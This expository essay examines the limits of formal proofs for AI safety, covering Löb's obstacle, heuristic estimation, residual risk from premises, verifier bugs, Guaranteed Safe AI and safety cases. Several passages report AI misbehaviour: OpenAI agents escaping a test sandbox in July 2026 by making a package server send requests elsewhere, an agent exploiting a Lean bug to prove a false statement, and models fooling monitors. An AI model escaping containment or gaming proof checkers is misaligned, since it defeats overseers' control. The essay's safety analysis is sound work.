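Franco and Gershenson study agents with limits on their memory, the size of the values they store and the running time of their tools. If a program can recognize each dangerous request, it is possible to decide whether such an agent will ever make one. However, this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input length. Computer scientists expect the worst cases of such problems to take exponential time, although nobody has proved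 it.

Some other computations provably have no large shortcut. This follows from the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Its proof is much like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but with a limit on the number of steps a program may run.

Let D be a program that takes the text of another program P, n symbols long, and runs P on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If P answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no", and otherwise D answers "yes". D needs somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, because it also has to count the steps and look up P's instructions. Suppose a program Q could predict D's answer for every input in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. When D receives Q's text, it runs Q to the end and gives the opposite answer, so Q's prediction is wrong.

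So no general method can predict D much faster than running it, even though D's text is short and fully visible. For an input of 50 symbols, D may need about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take 13 days at a billion steps a second. Someone might still know the answer for a particular input, since the theorem applies only to methods that work for every input.

The theorem also doesn't show that most computations lack a shortcut. Adding the numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. For most interesting questions about a large neural network, nobody knows whether a shortcut exists. Even when a program's full behavior can't be predicted quickly, some of its properties may be easy to deduce. For example, D answers only "yes" or "no", so it never outputs 11.

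### Trusting a successor

A different problem arises if an AI system can rewrite itself or build a successor. A property *tiles* if agents that have it preserve it when they modify themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a basic obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a system S that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do, since otherwise the successor would be of little use. It needs a general argument such as this:

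1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. If S proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can check the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is □φ → φ, meaning that if S proves φ, then φ is true, where φ is "this action is safe". To approve the successor in advance, the agent must prove the second step for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that all these actions are safe, including any dangerous ones. If S is reliable, it can't prove the second step for dangerous actions, so the agent can't complete the argument.

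Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1", that is, that S is consistent. If S proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. So a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true.

Löb's theorem helps FairBot because FairBot's code makes □φ → φ true for one statement. The self-modifying agent needs the same implication for many statements, some of them false. If the successor submitted each proof before acting, the agent could check it without trusting S in general, but every action would have to wait for the check.

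*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the wider problem as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is. One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. PA+1 is ordinary arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent that uses PA+10 can trust a successor that uses PA+9.

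Consistency is enough here if "safe" is a Π₁ claim. Kang and Kim explain that if a system proved that a program never causes a violation, and the program did cause one, the system could also prove the violation by following that run step by step, and would then contradict itself. So a consistent system never proves a false claim of this kind. But an agent that starts with PA+10 can approve only ten generations, because the last one uses PA and can't approve another that uses PA.

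*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) extends arithmetic with a separate notion of when a statement is *assertible*. This helps one agent accept another's judgment about a particular action, but accepting all of the other's future judgments is harder. One solution is to let the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean allowing it to rewrite only some parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

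Having one AI system check another doesn't obviously help. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a supervisor able to audit any general AI system would itself be a general AI system, so it would need its own supervisor. The paper accepts that there are ways around this, such as requiring each new version to come with a proof that a simple program can check, but each gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

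Another possibility is to drop the requirement of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Logical inductors, which are idealized markets in mathematical statements, also come to trust their later beliefs, though only in the long run.

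### Estimates weaker than proof

People who study a program's text often reach reasonable conclusions without proving them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want to make such *heuristic arguments* precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and gives an estimate that later arguments can change.

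Number theory has good examples. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so about 7.85% of the numbers in that range are prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, there would be about 0.0785² × 1,000,000 ≈ 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13.

But the two numbers aren't independent. If one is odd, so is the other, which doubles the estimate. If the first isn't divisible by 3, though, the second is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which reduces the estimate by a quarter. Making the same correction for 5, 7 and all other primes gives about 8,140. The true number is 8,169. The estimate is impressive, but no further calculation of this kind would turn it into a proof.

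Because heuristic estimates are open to revision, they may also avoid the problem with successors. Suppose someone finds an argument that another argument exists for some quantity being large. A system that trusted itself would raise its estimate without waiting to see the second argument. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a heuristic estimator could trust itself in this way, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.

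The Alignment Research Center, where much of this work has continued, reorganized its 2025 research around a more specific goal, according to its *ARC progress update*. It now aims to estimate the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. The center hopes that if sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents this as a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*.

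If the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, calculus gives the unit's average output as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating the average from 10,000 random inputs instead typically gives an error of about 0.006, and halving that error takes four times as many samples.

In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many nearly unrelated numbers, so its input approximately follows a bell curve. A method called *cumulant propagation* calculates the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, using the higher-order ones to correct for departures from the bell curve. It estimates the network's average output without using sample inputs.

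Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The best versions of the method beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was even larger for rare outputs, which a random sample may not contain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that this could eventually make training networks against rare failures much more efficient.

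These estimates are much less general than the guarantee for the clipped dose. They use the network's actual weights, so they have to be redone after retraining, and they can be wrong. The results so far are also limited to random networks. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and an estimate that treats dependent quantities as independent may miss the behavior that training produced. The Alignment Research Center hopes to extend its methods to trained networks and use them to reduce the chance of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can act differently later. The center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that model.

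## Relying on a theorem in a high-stakes decision

A hospital is deciding whether to connect its dosing software to 500 infusion pumps. An engineer has proved that the chance of a lethal overdose in the coming year is below one in a billion. The proof relies on assumptions about the pumps, the drug and the patients, and the bound is guaranteed only if they are true. The hospital also needs to know how likely that is.

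### Adding the doubt about the premises

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found the same gap in scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Let X be the harm, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Here P(X | A) is the chance of harm if the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it isn't. A theorem limits only P(X | A). Neither P(A) nor P(X | ¬A) can be more than 1, so if we count "the proof contains no mistake" as one of the premises,

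probability of harm ≤ the theorem's bound + the probability that a premise is false

If the theorem's bound is one in a billion and there is a 1% chance that its premises are false, the total risk is at most 1.0000001%. Tightening the bound to one in a trillion would barely change that total, while halving the doubt about the premises would cut it to about 0.5%. The hospital should therefore focus on checking the theorem's premises.

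The 1% is an upper bound, because a false premise doesn't always lead to harm. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If someone is trying to cause the harm, P(X | ¬A) is probably much higher, because an attacker looks for the premise that is false.

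Doubts of this size are realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1–1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts implying that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

They divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations to find out where the doubt lies. For the car with the safety filter, the theory is Newton's mechanics, the model includes brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s², and the calculation gives the stopping distance. Suppose we are 99.99% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculation. The chance that all three are right is about 98.9%, and the model accounts for nine-tenths of the doubt.

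*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that the reasoning behind such a number contains a mistake is far larger than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so uncertainty about the argument behind it is a reason to expect a higher risk rather than a lower one. They also point out that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.01%, provided that the flaws are unrelated. Two proofs that use the same model of the pump don't meet this condition.

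Doubt about a shared premise is also different from an ordinary failure rate. If each of the 500 pumps had an independent 1% chance of failing, the hospital would expect about five failures and could investigate after the first. If instead there is a 1% chance that a premise about all the pumps is false, probably nothing will go wrong, but every pump could be unsafe from the first day. The hospital can reduce this danger by connecting one pump first and watching it closely, but this isn't possible for decisions that affect everything at once.

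### Four places where the risk remains

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of a program's safety relies on and can't itself establish.

The *verifier*, the program that checks the proof, must accept only valid proofs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has accepted invalid ones. One recent version fixed a bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later version fixed three more, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to prove a false statement in two different ways. Anyone who can prove a false statement in such a system can prove any statement, including that a dangerous program is safe. People can reduce this risk by checking the proof again with an independent verifier, or by keeping the verifier small enough to inspect.

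The *formal theory*, meaning the axioms and rules of the proof system, must be consistent. Nobody can prove its consistency within the system, but mathematicians have studied the question for a century, so it is presumably the least of the four worries.

The mathematical definitions must mean what people intended. A proof that a program satisfies a formula called "no escape" doesn't show that the formula rules out every escape.

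Finally, a *schema* connects the symbols in the proof to the deployed system, and the system must not be able to do anything the mathematical model leaves out. When OpenAI tested the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July 2026, it treated the package server as a channel for downloading software. The agents found they could also make it send requests elsewhere. Kang and Kim observe that a safety proof for the sandbox as modeled in testing would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

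Many proofs can share a verifier, a theory and a set of definitions, so checking them carefully benefits every proof that uses them. But the schema has to be tested separately against each deployed system.

### Bugs in systems with proofs

Software that already has machine-checked proofs gives some evidence about which of these conditions fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even when a server crashes or the network loses a message. The researchers found 16 bugs:

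| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | in some circumstances a tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| The proved protocols themselves | 0 | |

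Chapar had such a bug. The proof about its algorithm was correct but assumed a reliable network, and its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice or not at all. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

Fonseca and colleagues searched the proved protocols for errors for more than eight months and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many known protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have removed a whole class of errors. The 16 bugs the researchers did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code and specification where proved and unproved parts meet. They built tests for those places that detect 13 of the 16.

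Three research prototypes are a small sample. The researchers also focused on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating systems. Still, the study supports testing hardest where a proof relies on something unproved.

### Networks that a verifier wrongly approved

A theorem can rest on the false premise that computer arithmetic is exact. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up many numbers, and different programs add them in different orders, so two computers can give slightly different outputs for the same weights and input.

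Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to defeat a verifier called MIPVerify. It is supposed to either prove that no change to an image below a certain size alters a network's classification, or find such a change. They attacked networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier was only just willing to certify it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would have lost the certificate.
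2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer.
3. They added tiny random changes to the resulting image until rounding errors tipped the real network into giving a different answer.

The verifier had "proved" that the final image could not exist. The attack worked on several standard programs for running networks, although each program needed its own images. Jia and Rinard also designed networks that misled a second verifier. Someone who submits a network for approval could do the same.

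Verifiers can deal with rounding error by accounting for it exactly or overestimating it. Another remedy is to use networks that calculate only with whole numbers. Leaving a margin for error is safe only if somebody has proved that the rounding error is smaller than the margin.

Rounding can break some guarantees that hold for every θ, but not others. The 10 mg clip still holds, because picking the smaller of two numbers involves no rounding. A ReLU network with non-negative weights also stays monotone if the program always adds in the same sequence, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The more flexible monotone design used at CERN relies on one term rising at least as much as another falls. Where the two cancel exactly, rounding could make the output dip slightly.

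### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to far more general AI systems by combining a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The car's safety filter is a small example. Its world model is the physics of braking, its specification forbids collisions, and the proof by induction is the certificate. For a general AI system, the world model would have to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by overestimating what could happen. The specification would have to express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided through collective deliberation.

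Dalrymple and colleagues allow several grades of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that, given the world model, the system satisfies the specification for all inputs. A weaker grade is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. This estimate might still be wrong with any amount of computing power that developers can obtain.

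The world model can also be a set of models or a probability distribution over them. This reduces the residual risk, because a proof that covers ten models fails only if reality differs from all ten.

Advocates of proof argue partly from the failures of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Advocates also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and with better theory the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. But as in the debate between Kosoy and Shah, bridges are an easy case because engineers can state the limits that a proof has to assume.

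### Can anyone write the world model?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in 2023 that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their main argument is that a proof doesn't get weaker as an opponent gets smarter, since even a superintelligence can't find an exploit in a program that has none. Even an untrusted AI system can supply the proof, since a simple program can check it.

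In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that proofs work on symbols but doubts that symbols can capture the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to get. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed limitations that engineers have understood for decades.

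Hatfield-Dodds makes the point about biology more bluntly in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the calculations would require quantum chemistry. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He thinks offering it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

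Defenders of formal methods concede that engineers have made limited use of them so far, and that this is some evidence of serious difficulties. But they argue that the situation is changing, because attackers will soon be much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics. Work that was too expensive to have human experts do may become routine.

This is a good answer for software and computer chips, where people wrote the rules that a proof starts from. It doesn't address Dickson's objection about biology, because even a machine that proves theorems effortlessly can't derive what a molecule does in the human body from premises that nobody knows.

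Defenders can also point out that an incomplete world model is good enough if it is cautious, like the one that assumes weak brakes on the wet road. But a model cautious enough to allow for everything we don't know about a new drug would have to allow that the drug could be fatal, and a filter based on it would block every new drug. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks more promising in environments people designed than in those they are still learning to understand.

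### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of the idea may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple led the programme, which had three parts. The first would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The second would use advanced AI to help experts construct the world models and to train verifiable systems. The third would test the gatekeeper in practical applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

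ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has since moved away from its original plan for that part and expanded its ambitions for the language and platform. The applications will now be mainly in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, directs the programme and has written a new version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

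ARIA says the core mission, a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, is unchanged, and expects the first efforts to focus on cybersecurity and microelectronics. In both fields, people designed the systems that the world model has to describe. Success there would show that AI can make proofs practical to produce, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate model of a hospital or an economy.

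### When proofs become cheap

AI systems have recently become good enough at writing proofs that engineers can get proofs that once would have taken too much work. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Lean-checked proofs for 89 published algorithms that make language models faster or smaller.

Some of these guarantees hold whatever the weights, such as the one for *speculative sampling*, in which a small model quickly drafts some tokens and a large model then checks them all in one pass. Let q(x) be the small model's probability for a token x and p(x) the large model's. The program keeps a drafted token x with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if that ratio is above 1. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) is greater than q(x), with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x).

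Suppose the small model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, while the large model gives "yes" 30% and "no" 70%. The program keeps a "yes" drafted by the small model half the time, so "yes" comes out 30% of the time. It always keeps a drafted "no", which gives 40%, and replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", which adds 30%. The resulting probabilities exactly match the large model's. The same calculation works for any two models, trained or untrained.

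Inventors of such methods often claim this exactness. Sadalski and colleagues used agents to prove it for eight published methods, including five whose inventors had claimed it without proof. One agent wrote each proof from the algorithm's code, and another translated it into Lean. An automatic test checked that the proof covered every line of the algorithm's logic.

When proofs take little effort to produce, developers can verify a network again every time they retrain it, which removes one of the main disadvantages of proofs about particular weights. They can also ask for a second proof that relies on different premises. A mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely if a checker has gone through every step.

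They do much less for the other premises. In Sadalski and colleagues' system, a language model also proposed the formal problem that all the algorithms in a field were supposed to solve. The researchers kept a formulation if a random sample of the algorithms could be formalized using it, and otherwise asked for a new one. This shows that the problem suits the proofs, but somebody still has to judge whether it is the one people care about. Exactly reproducing a model also doesn't make a faster program safe, because the model itself may be dangerous.

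OpenAI's October 2026 collection of AI-written mathematics raises the same issue. Kang and Kim report that its entry for a famous problem about where a function called zeta can equal zero includes a formal statement in Lean, but that the catalogue lists the review status as "unchecked". A checker can confirm that the formal statement has a proof, but people have to read the definitions to settle whether it is the statement number theorists have in mind.

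A small mistake can make a formal statement worthless. Suppose a hospital asks for a proof that a program never gives a patient with a valid prescription more than 10 mg of a drug, but an error in the definition of "valid prescription" means that no prescription qualifies. The statement is then true of every program, including one that gives 4,000 mg, and the checker will accept the proof. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may well find such an error before anyone else does.

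People can look for slips like this without reading the proof. They can ask for an example of a valid prescription, or check that the specification rejects a program they know to be dangerous. A specification is usually much shorter than the program and its proof. When proofs are easy to produce, people can spend their time checking the specification, which they still have to do because it requires human judgment.

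### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation already has rules for using proofs in approval decisions. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis. They must show that their method never certifies a false property, and state and justify every assumption. They must also still run tests on the real hardware. The regulator therefore accepts the theorem's bound but asks for evidence about its premises.

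Machine learning fits these rules badly, because a requirement such as "recognize a runway" has no formula. Delseny and colleagues note that standards for aircraft, trains and cars developed gradually and by consensus, and they expect the same for machine learning. They limited their analysis to systems that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service, so an agent that keeps learning in service would need a different kind of argument.

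In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants for quantified bounds on how well a model will generalize. This gives theorems relating training error to true error a direct role in certification. The first premise of these theorems is that the training data came from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, so an inspector looking for the weak point should start with how the manufacturer collected the data.

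### Safety cases

A theorem usually supports only part of a decision, so people need to combine it with tests, inspections and judgment. Safety-critical industries have long done this with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The core of one might look like this for the claim that the dosing software will not give a lethal single dose. The figures are invented.

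| Premise | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No patient on these wards would die from 10 mg | clinical studies | 0.5% |
| The pumps deliver the amount that the software requests | bench tests | 0.2% |
| The pumps run the version that the proof covers | digital signatures | 0.1% |
| The processor compares numbers correctly | the maker's tests | 0.01% |
| The proof is valid | an automatic checker | 0.001% |

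The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the chances in the table, about 0.8%, even if the failures are related. The table also shows that checking the proof again would barely reduce this total. Lowering the limit to 5 mg would make the first premise much more likely to hold, but some patients could then not be treated properly. Excluding newborns from the first trial might help as much with less of a drawback.

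Nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and a table of guesses can give false confidence, but Ord and colleagues' argument works with rough values. Even if the 0.5% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the clinical premise still clearly matters far more than the proof checker.

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

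Several of the guidelines are meant to find false premises. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes how they are supposed to work. After a team writes its safety case, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected training.

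Under this last rule, a safety case can expire. A theorem stays true, but the evidence for its premises may not hold up, so a decision to rely on the theorem needs a list of discoveries that would reverse that decision.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. The company had also concluded from the July attack that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If no attempt succeeds, the tests support only an upper limit on the breakout rate, like the 3/n bound, for attackers of that strength.

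In a safety case, one can't just multiply the failure rates of a sandbox and a monitor to get the chance that both fail. They may fail together, as separately written versions of one program can, because a model that can escape the sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor.

Theorems can currently support claims about containment better than the claim that training has given a model good intentions, because nobody can yet state that second claim formally.

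The following table gives, for each kind of guarantee, a decision that it can inform and the premise to check first.

| Guarantee | Decision it can inform | Premise to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A property of every setting of the weights | whether developers can retrain without checking that property again | the property is the one that matters, and the hardware preserves it |
| A limit on serial computation between readable tokens | which architecture to train | people can really read the tokens |
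| A safety filter | whether an unproved controller may run a machine | the world model includes everything the machine and its surroundings can do |
| A proof about one trained network | whether to release that version | the verifier allows for the rounding in the deployed program |
| A bound on test error or true error | whether to approve a system for a known population | the samples are independent and come from that population |
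| A regret bound | how to choose among forecasters or methods | at least one of them is good, and the user can survive the errors |
| A bound for a learner with a mentor | whether a system may learn where some mistakes are permanent | the mentor is safe, and the learner recognizes unfamiliar situations or has a correct hypothesis |
| A theorem about competent agents | what to look for inside an agent, or which behavior to test | the agent is as competent as the theorem requires |
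| A proof about a program's code | whether to run the program or accept a successor | the formal statement means what people intended, and the deployed system matches the model |
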